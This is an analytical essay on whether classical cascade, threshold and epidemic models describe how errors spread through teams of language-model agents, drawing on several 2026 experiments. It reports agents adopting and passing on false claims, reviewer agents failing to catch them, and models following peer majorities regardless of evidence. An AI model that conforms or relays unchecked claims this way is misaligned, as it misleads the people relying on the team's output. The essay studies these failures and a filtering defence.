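# Do classical cascade models describe how failures spread among language-model agents?

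## What do cascade models assume, and how could agents violate it?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. An agent is such a model run with instructions, a context (the text in front of it) and sometimes a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Developers now often set several agents to work on one task. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building such teams, agents converse and call tools; in MetaGPT, they follow operating procedures modelled on those of human workplaces. One agent's output becomes part of another agent's context, which lets the team divide its work but also lets mistakes spread. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six frameworks and found that a single small error could grow into a false consensus of the whole team as agents cited and reused it over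 several rounds.

Sociologists, epidemiologists and marketing researchers modelled this kind of spread for decades before language models existed. In their cascade models, a rumour, a new product or a disease spreads along the links of a network, either through separate chance transmissions or because enough of a person's neighbours have already adopted it. Researchers now apply these models to agents. Whether the models suit agents depends on their assumptions, most of which can be seen in a small example.

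Imagine five agents writing software. The planner says the project needs version 2 of pandas, a data-analysis library, when it actually needs version 1. A coder, a tester and a documentation writer read the planner's message. A reviewer, who hasn't read that message, reads the work of those three and decides whether to approve it.

An agent can receive or even repeat the planner's claim without adopting it. Xie and colleagues count a false claim as adopted when an agent's output entails it, or when the agent's conclusion or action depends on having the claim in its context. A coder that writes code that runs only under version 2 has adopted the claim, even if it never mentions it. A tester that reports a conflict between the planner's message and the requirements file repeats the claim but rejects it.

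### Independent cascades

The independent cascade model grew out of marketing research and probability theory, and *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) gave it the form now in general use. Each node of a network is either active, meaning that it has adopted, or inactive. The process starts from a set of active seeds and runs in steps. When node v becomes active, it gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour w, and it succeeds with a probability p(v,w) specific to that link. Earlier events do not change this probability. If the attempt succeeds, w is active in the next step; if it fails, v never tries w again. The process stops when no further activations are possible.

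If every link has the same transmission probability, β = 0.3, and the coder, the tester and the writer have all adopted the planner's error, the reviewer avoids the error only when all three attempts to transmit it fail. This happens with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so the reviewer adopts the error with probability 1 − 0.343 = 0.657.

To analyse whole networks, Kempe and colleagues used a method that relies on the independence assumption. Since nothing in the history can change a link's probability, one can flip the coins for all the links before the process begins. A link is live if its coin came up in favour of transmission. A node ends up active exactly when a path of live links leads to it from a seed, so the order of events doesn't affect which nodes end up active. In the five-agent team, each route from the planner through one colleague to the reviewer has two links, so it is live with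 probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Because the three routes share no links, the reviewer adopts with probability 1 − 0.91³ = 0.246. The expected number of adopters, including the planner, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.246, about 2.15.

The marketing version gives each existing adopter a new chance to persuade a buyer in every period, whereas the rule of Kempe and colleagues gives it only one chance. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2001), in *Using Complex Systems Analysis to Advance Marketing Theory Development*, simulated a market of 1,000 potential buyers. A buyer who has not yet adopted does so in a given period with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^k, where k is the number of existing adopters, q is the chance that any one of them persuades the buyer in that period, and p is the chance that advertising does. Their companion paper, *Talk of the network*, splits q into a higher probability for close contacts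 and a lower one for acquaintances. With q = 0.3 and no advertising, a lone adopter persuades a buyer within three periods with probability 0.657, the same as for three adopters in one period. It is not obvious which version suits a team of agents, because the planner may send its message only once, but the message can stay in the coder's context for the rest of the job.

### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assumes that people have different thresholds for acting and leaves out chance. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter applied the idea to strikes, voting, migration and rumours. For rumours, the threshold is a level of credulity, since some people need to hear a story from more than one person before they believe it enough to pass it on. If F(x) is the share of a group with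 thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The process settles at a point where F(r) = r.

Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people in a square with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the crowd is practically the same, but the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer individual dispositions from collective outcomes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, add the converse case, in which a group has a strong interest in acting together but everyone waits for somebody else to act first.

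In Granovetter's equation, everybody responds to the whole group. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, placed the threshold rule on a sparse random network, where each node responds only to its neighbours, and used it to explain why a small shock occasionally sets off a very large cascade. The threshold is the fraction of a node's neighbours that must adopt before the node does. With a threshold of 0.3, one adopter among three neighbours is enough to convert a node, but one among ten is not. Neighbours who have not adopted therefore count against adoption, whereas in the independent cascade model they have no effect because they make no attempt to convert the node.

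If the reviewer has a fixed threshold of two, it adopts with probability 0 when one colleague has adopted and with probability 1 when two have. Observers seldom know an individual's threshold, so the linear threshold model of Kempe and colleagues treats it as random. Each neighbour w of a node v has a weight b(v,w) for its influence on v, and these weights add up to at most 1. The model draws v's threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and v adopts once the total weight of its adopting neighbours reaches that threshold. A number drawn this way is at most 0.6 with probability 0.6, so the chance of adoption equals the total weight of the adopting neighbours. If the neighbours have equal weights, this chance rises linearly with the number of adopters.

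### One family of adoption curves

An adoption curve gives the probability that an agent adopts a claim for each number of peers who endorse it. The table shows four possible curves for the reviewer. The S-shaped curve is invented for illustration, but Banerjee and Moghaddas measured curves of that general shape in small language models (*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, 2026).

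| Reviewer's rule | No adopters | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, β = 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.657 |
| Uniformly random threshold, weights of 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fixed threshold of two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S-shaped rule | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The general threshold model covers all four. In it, each node v has a function f that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each set S of adopting neighbours. Adding a neighbour to S must never lower f(S) (f is monotone), and f must be zero when S is empty. The node draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and adopts once f(S) reaches it. Each row of the table is one choice of f.

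There is a general cascade model too, in which the success of an attempt may depend on which neighbours have already tried and failed, provided that the order of the attempts makes no difference to the final probability. In the expanded journal version of their work, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, proved that the two general models are the same process under two descriptions. Given f, the probability that neighbour u succeeds after the neighbours in S have failed is

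[f(S with u added) − f(S)] / [1 − f(S)].

The formula gives 0.3 for every attempt in the table's first row, as it should. For the straight line in the second row, it gives 0.3, then 0.43, then 0.75. The second rule therefore contains a good deal of reinforcement, although it looks neutral in the table. A reviewer that has resisted two colleagues must have a threshold above 0.6, and a third colleague covers three quarters of the remaining range.

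Because of this equivalence, "cascade" and "threshold" models differ less than their names suggest. The independent cascade and linear threshold models are still different special cases, and neither can be rewritten as the other. But evidence that a colleague's attempt is more likely to succeed after others have tried and failed would refute only the first row of the table, where every attempt has the same probability of 0.3. To show that agents fall outside the whole family, an experiment would have to find something that no permitted f can produce, such as a probability that falls as endorsements accumulate, or an outcome that depends on the order in which the messages arrive.

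### One source or several

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) draw a distinction that is independent of these formulas. In a simple contagion, contact with one source can be enough for transmission. A complex contagion requires contact with two or more sources. A disease that usually takes ten encounters to catch is still a simple contagion, because all ten may be with the same carrier. If each exposure succeeds with probability P, the probability that at least one of E exposures succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^E, even if they all come from one source. For the reviewer, the question is whether three messages from the coder have the same effect as one message each from the coder, the tester and the writer.

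Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources: the benefits of an action may grow with the number of participants, a claim may need credibility, a practice may need legitimacy, and emotion may build up in a crowd. Credibility applies most readily to a false fact in an agent team. Hearing a story from several people makes it less likely that one of them invented it, but only if the sources are independent. In the five-agent team, all three of the reviewer's sources got the error from the planner.

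This distinction changes the effect of a long tie, which connects two otherwise distant parts of a network. A long tie is a shortcut for a simple contagion, but a complex contagion may fail to spread across a single one because the node at the far end has only one adopting neighbour. It then needs several ties between the same two neighbourhoods, which Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, and randomly rewiring a clustered network can stop it entirely. This result is sensitive to how exact the threshold is. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) adds some noise to the threshold rule and reaches the opposite conclusion, that forming long ties increases spread more than closing triangles does. Since language models usually produce their output by random sampling, a perfectly sharp threshold would be surprising in an agent.

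### Models with recovery

Epidemic models add the possibility that an infection ends. In the SIR model, each individual is susceptible, infected or recovered. An infected individual transmits to each susceptible contact with probability β per round and recovers with probability δ per round, after which it is immune. A coder behaves this way if it has checked the requirements file and can no longer be persuaded to accept version 2. In the SIS model, individuals become susceptible again when they recover, like a coder that drops the claim in one round and picks it up again two rounds later. The independent cascade model is a special case of SIR in which every infection lasts exactly one round, except that a "recovered" node still holds the claim and has only stopped passing it on.

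Write s(i,t) for the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. A common approximate form of SIS on a network is

s(i,t+1) = (1 − δ) s(i,t) + [1 − s(i,t)] × [1 − Π(1 − β s(j,t))],

where the product Π runs over the agents j whose messages reach i. The first term holds the adopters that keep the claim. The second holds the non-adopters that take it up, by the same "at least one attempt succeeds" calculation as before. Xie and colleagues use this form for agent teams. Whether a small seed grows at first depends on β, δ and the network's spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of its matrix.

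Repeated attempts and recovery change the prediction a good deal even when β stays the same. Suppose the reviewer's three colleagues hold the error permanently. With one attempt per link, the reviewer adopts it with probability 0.657. With a new attempt every round and no recovery, the reviewer is certain to adopt it eventually. With a new attempt every round and recovery at δ = 0.2, the reviewer alternately adopts and drops the error, holding it in about 77 per cent of rounds in the long run.

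Kempe and colleagues also extended threshold models to allow reversals. Each node draws a new threshold at every step and is active or inactive accordingly. They then make a separate copy of every node for every time step and link each copy to its neighbours' copies from the previous step. In this larger network, no node ever has to switch off. An agent that changes its mind is therefore a problem for the basic cascade model, but not a serious one for the wider family of models.

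### Six assumptions

The models differ in their formulas and share most of their premises. Agents could break any of the following.

- An agent either has adopted the claim or has not. Agents can also hedge, assert a claim in one paragraph and qualify it in the next, or rely on it without stating it. An experimenter who wants a yes or a no has to draw the line somewhere, and β will depend on where the line falls.
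- The item stays the same as it spreads. In the models it is only a label. Agents paraphrase, and the planner's guess about pandas may reach the reviewer as "version 2, confirmed in testing", which is a different claim and a more persuasive one.
- The probabilities are fixed in advance. A link has its β, or a node its f, before the process starts, whatever the message contains. In their experiments Kempe and colleagues chose the values themselves and left aside the problem of inferring them from data. Banerjee and Moghaddas object that an agent reads the claim and weighs its source before adopting it, so a number attached to the link leaves out much of what decides the outcome.
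- Attempts are independent. This belongs to the independent cascade model and its epidemic relatives; threshold models drop it. An agent normally reads several messages in one context and produces one answer, and there is no particular reason why the answer should come out as though each message had tossed its own coin.
- More exposure never reduces adoption. Even the general threshold model requires this. A reviewer that meets the same sentence three times, word for word, might suspect copying and check the requirements file. An agent might also backfire, becoming more confident in its own answer after a peer disagrees.
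- Agents have no common cause of failure. In the general threshold model f is zero for the empty set, so nobody but a seed adopts without an adopting neighbour, and different nodes draw their thresholds independently. Agents that run on one base model (the underlying trained language model) may share a false belief from training, and then all of them assert it with no transmission at all.

Goldenberg and colleagues' advertising term p allows adoption without contact, but each buyer's response to the advertising is a separate draw, so the term does not solve the problem of common causes. Suppose the coder, the tester and the writer run on the same base model with nearly the same instructions, and so react identically to the planner. With probability 0.3 all three adopt the error, and otherwise none does. The average number of adopters among them is still 0.9, but the effect on the reviewer's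 risk depends on its adoption curve. The risk falls from 0.246 to 0.197 under independent attempts, rises from 0.216 to 0.30 under a fixed threshold of two, and stays at 0.27 on the straight line. A modeller who measured each agent alone and got every probability right would still misjudge the team by assuming independence.

### Four meanings of "describes"

Matching a model to an observed curve of adopters over time by adjusting its parameters is a weak test of whether it describes the spread. Centola and Macy point out that simple and complex contagions often produce similar S-shaped growth. Goldenberg and colleagues generated 100 artificial diffusions, one for each combination of p and q, and fitted the Bass model to them. The Bass model is a standard marketing equation for total sales that does not represent individual buyers, yet its average R², the share of variation that the fit accounts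 for, was 0.95. In a further 2,401 simulations, they let buyers differ in how easily others influenced them, which barely changed the fitted values. When the differences were very large, 82 per cent of buyers adopted within about 30 periods and the rest adopted over more than 200. Goldenberg and colleagues note that the overall fit may look reasonable even in that case.

The five-agent team has the same problem. Suppose the coder, tester and writer still each adopt independently with probability 0.3, and only the reviewer's rule varies. The expected number of adopters is 2.15 with independent attempts, 2.17 with a uniformly random threshold and 2.12 with a fixed threshold of two. An experimenter who recorded only the reviewer's final verdict would need about 800 runs to distinguish independent attempts from the fixed threshold by two standard errors. If the experimenter also recorded how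 many colleagues had adopted before each verdict, a few dozen runs would be enough to tell the two rules apart.

A stronger claim is that a model predicts spread on a new topology, meaning a different pattern of who can send messages to whom. To make that prediction, the modeller must apply parameters from one network to another without refitting them. The shape of the adoption curve then matters, because rewiring that helps a simple contagion spread can block a complex one.

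Classical models offer little help in predicting, before a run, how far an untested claim will spread among these agents. Each new claim has its own β, and the theory does not supply its value. A modeller would need to explain how β depends on the claim's content, for instance on how plausible the claim is to the base model.

People responsible for an agent team will probably care most about the fourth meaning, predicting an intervention. Such predictions can depend heavily on the transmission probability, as Kempe and colleagues found when they simulated cascades on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authorship and compared ways of choosing whom to activate first. With a transmission probability of 1 per cent, each chosen physicist activated about three others on average. At 10 per cent, one well-chosen physicist activated almost a quarter of the network, and beyond twelve choices,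 picking people at random did better than picking the best connected. Their step-by-step selection method is guaranteed to achieve at least about 63 per cent of the best possible spread in the independent cascade and linear threshold models. They also proved that when thresholds are fixed and known in advance, no efficient method can offer any useful guarantee unless P = NP.

Suppose the agent team's operator blocks the tester's messages to the reviewer. The reviewer's risk falls by 30 per cent under independent attempts, from 0.246 to 0.172, and by 58 per cent under a fixed threshold of two, from 0.216 to 0.09. The percentage reduction is almost twice as large under the threshold rule, even though the two rules were hard to tell apart by their totals.

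## Can a cascade equation reproduce an error spreading through an agent team?

The strongest support for the classical models comes from Xie and colleagues, who derived a cascade equation for agent teams and fitted it to four communication layouts. In each layout, the fitted equation came within a few percentage points of the observed spread. They also followed one false claim through six agent frameworks and found that it usually reached every agent. How strongly these results support the equation depends on what the researchers measured and whether other equations would have fitted equally well.

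### Deriving the update rule

Let X(i,t) be 1 if agent i has adopted the claim at round t and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent that has not adopted reads messages from several senders, and each sender that has adopted makes one attempt to convert it, succeeding independently with probability β. If k of the senders have adopted, all the attempts fail with probability (1 − β)^k. This equals the product Π[1 − βX(j,t)] over all senders j, since a sender that has not adopted contributes a factor of 1.

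X changes from run to run. The equation deals instead with s(i,t), the average of X over many runs, and the average of a product is not in general the product of the averages. The mean-field approximation treats them as equal. It replaces each X(j,t) with s(j,t), so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds becomes

1 − Π[1 − βs(j,t)].

The approximation would be exact if the senders adopted independently. But suppose the coder, tester and writer in the five-agent team always adopt together, and do so in half of all runs. With β = 0.3, the reviewer adopts with probability 0.5 × 0.657 = 0.33, while the approximation gives 1 − 0.85³ = 0.39.

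The next step is to multiply this chance by 1 − s(i,t), the probability that the agent has not yet adopted the claim. This ignores another correlation, between the reader and its senders. Adding (1 − δ) s(i,t), the probability that the agent has already adopted the claim and keeps it, completes the SIS equation given earlier. For agents, δ combines forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.

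Xie and colleagues call the mechanism an independent cascade, although adopters try again every round and can recover. In *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (2009), Gómez, Arenas and colleagues used almost the same rule for diseases, with an extra term for individuals who recover and catch the disease again within one step. They justified the independence assumption by arguing that disorder in large networks keeps correlations from persisting, and their simulations on networks of 500 to 100,000 nodes agreed closely with the equation. The assumption is much less suited to a team of five. This kind of approximation overestimates infection, especially when nodes have few neighbours, according to *The SIS process on Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2024).

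### When a small error should grow

Early in a spread every s(i,t) is small. The factor 1 − s(i,t) is then close to 1, and the chance of at least one success is close to the sum of the separate chances, βΣs(j,t). Let A be the matrix with a 1 wherever agent i reads agent j and a 0 elsewhere. The rule becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t),

where s(t) lists the probabilities for all the agents and I is the identity matrix. Repeated multiplication by a matrix eventually produces growth at the rate of its largest eigenvalue, here 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. This exceeds 1 when βρ(A) > δ. If every agent reads d others, ρ(A) = d, and the condition is that one adopter wins more than δ new adopters per round, which is the rate at which adopters are lost.

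For five agents in a mesh, where everyone reads everyone else, the spectral radius ρ(A) is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, it is 2, because *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) gives √m for a star with m leaves. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves that it is 0 for any network without loops. A one-way chain has no loops, so it fails the growth condition however large β is. Yet in Xie and colleagues' experiment, on average 92 per cent of the agents in the chain were infected.

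The largest eigenvalue describes long-run spread, but a pipeline finishes too soon for it to apply. With the values fitted to the chain, β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, the largest eigenvalue is only 0.995, yet a seed in the first agent almost doubles the expected number of adopters in the first round. The error moves down the line and cannot return to the start. *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) describes the same behaviour on strongly directed networks, where an epidemic can reach most of the system before dying out. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, state a similar condition with the usual proviso that the network be irreducible, meaning that every agent can reach every other.

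In networks with loops, almost any β satisfies the condition at the recovery rates that Xie and colleagues found. A loop makes ρ(A) at least 1, and their largest fitted δ was 0.025, so any β above 0.025 is enough. They describe the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### How closely the equation fits

For the fits, Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, twenty times in each layout. The fourth layout was a chain with some backward links added at random. For each layout, they used a grid search to find the β and δ that gave the smallest mean squared error.

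| Layout | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Mean squared error | Observed final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 0.0008 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.0008 | 92% |
| Chain with some backward links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.0045 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.0016 | 98% |

These errors mean the equation was typically off by about 3 to 7 percentage points, which is impressive with only two parameters. But the item that spread was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected when its output contained the exact string, so the fits describe copying. Agents could copy the codeword without believing anything and had no evidence to check it against, so correction was unlikely to appear in these runs.

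The fitting procedure would also have hidden any recovery after a run reached full coverage, because Xie and colleagues counted every agent as infected for all remaining rounds. Every run in the star ended at full coverage, so a fitted δ of zero is not surprising there.

The starting value also came from the data. Every agent began at the average coverage observed in the first round, which left four points for fitting two parameters. This also removed the seed's position from the calculation. The first agent in a chain reads no other agent, so in the fitted equation its probability can never rise above that average, even if it was given the codeword.

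### The fitted β is not a property of the agents

The fitted β ranges from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. If β measured how susceptible an agent is, it should stay roughly the same when the same kind of agent works in a different layout. Xie and colleagues fitted both parameters separately for each layout and did not use the values from one to predict another.

Such a prediction would have failed badly in at least one case. Suppose the first agent in the chain has the codeword, no agent drops it, and β is 0.37, as in the mesh. The codeword then spreads to 0.37 more agents per round on average. After four rounds, 1 + 4 × 0.37 = 2.48 of the five agents have it. That is 50 per cent, rising to 57 per cent after a fifth round, whereas the observed figure was 92 per cent.

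The two values of β are hard to reconcile even with a more general adoption curve. At β = 0.37, an agent in the mesh whose four peers have all adopted the codeword adopts it in a given round with probability 1 − 0.63⁴ = 0.84. At β = 0.92, an agent in the chain adopts it with probability 0.92 after reading one adopter's message. Taken literally, four adopters are less persuasive than one, which no general threshold model allows. Sampling error and the mean-field approximation may explain some of the gap. An agent with four messages to read may also be less likely to reproduce any particular string, or the second, third and fourth copies of a codeword may add less than independent attempts would. Niu and colleagues analyse another possibility, in which a sender has a fixed total influence and each link weakens as links are added.

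β varies with the claim too: Xie and colleagues found that changing only the framing of a false claim moved its adoption from rare to frequent in most frameworks.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism

An independent cascade is one explanation of the curves in the table, but the experiment had little power to exclude others. In the chain, no agent reads more than one peer, so independent attempts and threshold rules both reduce to the probability of adopting the error after reading one adopter. In the star, only the hub reads several peers. Every agent does in the mesh, so most of the evidence on whether attempts are independent comes from that layout.

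Even there, the average curve cannot distinguish independent attempts from strong reinforcement. For five fully connected agents with one seed and no recovery, independent attempts at β = 0.37 give an expected coverage of 50, 80, 94 and 99 per cent after the first four rounds. With reinforcement, an agent might instead adopt in a given round with probability 1/3 if one peer has adopted, 2/3 if two have, and 1 if three or more have. The expected coverage is then 47, 82, 96 and 99 per cent. The mean squared difference between the two curves is 0.0004, half the smallest error in the table. Twenty runs would not help much, since the average coverage after the first round would still have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

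Xie and colleagues compared their equation with an alternative in which exposure accumulates as a continuous hazard and k adopters convert an agent with probability 1 − exp(−βk). The alternative fitted the chain much worse, with an error of 0.0174 against 0.0008. However, its formula also describes k independent attempts, each succeeding with probability 1 − exp(−β). The search capped β at 1, which limits that probability to 0.63, and the fitted value for the chain reached the cap. This probably explains the poor fit. A threshold model would have been a more informative comparison.

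Roberts and Pashler make a similar argument about models in psychology. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, they object that a close fit doesn't show how many outcomes the theory could not have fitted, or how firmly the data exclude those outcomes. They recommend working out which results a theory rules out, then checking whether any of those results were plausible. Requiring the same β across layouts would have limited the results the cascade equation could fit.

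More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, proved that in a well-mixed population, two simple contagions that help each other spread can produce exactly the same infection curve as one complex contagion. But in their network simulations, the number of infected neighbours at the moment of infection distinguished an ordinary simple contagion from both interacting and complex contagions.

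### One false claim in six frameworks

The framework experiments tracked a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. Xie and colleagues did not count an agent as infected if it explicitly rejected the notice, so this measure is closer to adoption than the codeword test was. They used teams of three or four agents, several with a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

| Framework | Layout | Final coverage |
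|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

The claim spread step by step along the chains, spread suddenly in the stars once the hub had adopted it, and saturated the meshes within about three rounds. A cascade model predicts this order of events, and the reviewers did not reliably stop the spread. But the five frameworks at 100 per cent had no variation between runs, and total saturation fits any model in which transmission is likely and recovery is rare. The claim also started in the entry agent's system-level instructions, which agents are trained to follow. The experiment therefore measures how far a claim spreads after a very strong start, and is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes that agents make mid-job.

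LangChain is the most informative case because it did not saturate. Its coverage had a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points between runs. For a chain of four agents, each with one chance to convert the next, the classical model with β = 0.92, the value fitted in the codeword experiment, predicts an average coverage of 88.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 23.4 points. Both figures are very close to what Xie and colleagues observed. If the three later agents had failed independently, the same average would have come with a standard deviation of only about 15 points.

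Two facts weaken this success. First, MetaGPT is also a four-agent chain, and the same calculation predicts that at least one agent stays uninfected in 22 per cent of runs, but every MetaGPT run reached full coverage. Second, Xie and colleagues classify LangChain as a directed chain but also write that each role reads the accumulated output of everyone upstream. If so, the fourth agent can read output from up to three adopters, and β = 0.92 gives an expected coverage of 98 per cent instead of 89. The prediction therefore works only if LangChain is modelled as a simple chain, though both models are reasonable.

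### Where the error starts

In the two star frameworks, Xie and colleagues compared a claim that started with the hub, which coordinates the team, with one that started with a worker.

| Framework | Start at the hub | Start at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

Cascade models predict the direction of this difference, since a worker's error must pass through the hub to reach anyone else, but they do not easily predict its size. In the linear approximation, a seed's importance depends on its entry in the leading eigenvector of A. In a star with three workers, the hub's entry is about 1.7 times a worker's, whereas the observed ratios were 6.3 and 10.3.

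The full equation does no better. Xie and colleagues fitted it to LangGraph runs and obtained β = 0.42. If that value applied in both directions and adopters kept the claim, an error starting with a worker would reach 75 per cent of a four-agent team after four rounds. When agents have repeated chances to pass on an error and almost never recover from it, starting at the edge only delays the spread.

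The low figures are also odd, because the seeded worker alone makes up 25 per cent of a team of four. If the rate includes that worker, averages of 9.7 and 15.9 per cent mean that it often failed to adopt the claim or never got a turn. LangGraph's supervisor decides which worker acts next, so some of the difference may come from which workers get a turn. A hub may also persuade its workers more easily than they persuade it. The original independent cascade model can represent this asymmetry with a separate probability for each direction of a link, but Xie and colleagues' equation has one β for the whole team.

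### Correcting and blocking the error

Xie and colleagues report that errors become harder to reverse the longer they circulate. As evidence, they cite an average of 1.0 polluted rounds before an intervention at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4, and 3.9 before one at step 6. This measure counts the erroneous material produced before the intervention, so it would rise with delay in almost any model. It doesn't show whether agents resist late corrections more strongly than early ones. If they did, δ in the equation would fall over time.

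They also built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares these with claims already confirmed, and returns those that fail. Its fastest mode reduced final coverage from 80 to 18 per cent in LangGraph and from 76 to 17 per cent in AutoGen. The checks made little difference without blocking, as only 3.1 per cent of runs then ended with an uninfected result, against 2.2 per cent with no defence.

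The filter lowers the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 in LangGraph and from 0.26 to 0.05 in AutoGen. Xie and colleagues got the lower values by refitting the equation with the filter running, so they described the filter's effect but did not predict it. However, β fell by nearly the same proportion in both frameworks, 83 and 81 per cent. A modeller could measure the reduction in one framework, apply it to the unfiltered β of another, and forecast the coverage before switching the filter on.

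## Do agents react to each exposure separately or to how many peers agree?

The average curves in Xie and colleagues' experiment could not show whether agents responded to each message separately or to the number of peers who agreed. A more direct test is to show one agent different numbers of endorsing peers and record its decision each time. Several research groups have done this, and in most of their experiments the probability of adoption follows an S-shaped curve.

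If each exposure is an independent attempt, the probability of adoption follows a concave curve, which is steepest at the start and then flattens. At β = 0.3, the first adopting peer adds 0.30 to the probability, the second 0.21 and the third about 0.15. On an S-shaped curve, the first peers add very little and later ones add a lot. Giving each agent its own β can't produce an S-shaped curve, because the average of concave curves is still concave.

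### Reading the curve from a model's output scores

Banerjee and Moghaddas asked an agent whether it accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. A model cannot look up the answer, and changing the temperature makes the forecast more or less plausible. They told the agent that k of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and the others had not given an opinion. The agent had to reply with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE.

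Banerjee and Moghaddas didn't count replies. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and these scores determine how likely it is to produce each one. If a is the score for the first token of ADOPT and d the score for the first token of DECLINE, the probability of adoption is

1 / [1 + exp(−(a − d))].

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 0.88. Repeating this for k from 0 to 10 gives the whole adoption curve without sampling error. The threshold is the number of peers at which the curve crosses 0.5, interpolated between whole numbers.

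The curves were S-shaped for both Qwen2.5-3B, the main model, and Mistral-7B, and also when the claim was about commuting times instead of temperatures. Less plausible claims needed more support. Mistral's threshold was 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The source mattered just as much. Qwen accepted a plausible forecast after endorsements from 3 professional meteorologists, but needed 9.4 peers if the prompt described the peers as known for spreading rumours. The agent also needed more endorsements to accept 22°C when the prompt described a heat wave or a cold snap.

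An S-shaped curve can arise without anything like peer pressure. Suppose an agent initially gives a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, and each endorsement triples the odds. The probability is then about 3 per cent after one endorsement, 8 after two, 21 after three, 45 after four and 71 after five. The probability follows an S-shaped curve even though every peer has the same effect on the odds. An agent could therefore weigh each exposure separately and still violate the independent cascade model, which requires each attempt to have the same chance of success. But a careful reasoner of this kind would give an expert's endorsement more weight, which would make the curve steeper, whereas Banerjee and Moghaddas report that their curves have a common shape and differ mainly in position.

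They also argue that plausibility, source and persona (the character that the prompt assigns to the agent) act through a single dimension, the claim's coherence with what the agent already believes. They measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas, and put them in a table with one row per claim. After they subtracted each row's mean, one component accounted for 98 per cent of the remaining variance. A model that added the effects of the three factors explained 92 per cent of the variation in thresholds.

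The 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting the row means removes the claim's average effect. Even if the three factors worked by unrelated mechanisms, the subtraction would make all the rows identical as long as their effects added up, and one component would account for all the remaining variation. The data do support a trade-off in which a better source makes up for a less plausible claim.

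### How much of the threshold comes from the prompt?

The standard persona in these experiments includes the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which is almost a threshold rule. Agents with a "hardened" or "skeptical" persona never adopted the forecast, however many peers endorsed it, while "credulous" agents needed only one endorsement. Qwen was sensitive to plausibility only with the standard persona. The figures of 3 and 9.4 peers therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the model.

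The prompt also includes the number of peers who agree. In a working team, an agent has to notice how many agree from the messages it reads.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, left out both features. Their prompt listed the other agents one by one, under random names and in random order, with the opinion each supported. It then asked which opinion the agent wanted to support, without assigning a persona or telling it to follow anyone. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, including political positions and choices such as cats or dogs, nearly all the responses fitted the same S-shaped function:

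P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[c(m + h)]}.

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, c is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own leaning. The function is another way of writing the curve in which each additional supporter multiplies the odds by a constant.

Whether a prompt lists the peers individually or states a total can matter in large groups. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an earlier paper by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, found that for most models the pull towards the majority weakens once the group is large enough. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) traced this weakening in GPT-4o to having to count the peers, since it disappeared when the prompt included a tally. But every model tested recognised a 75 per cent majority at every group size, so including a tally probably matters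 little in a team of ten. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 always followed even narrow majorities, which is close to a fixed threshold of one half.

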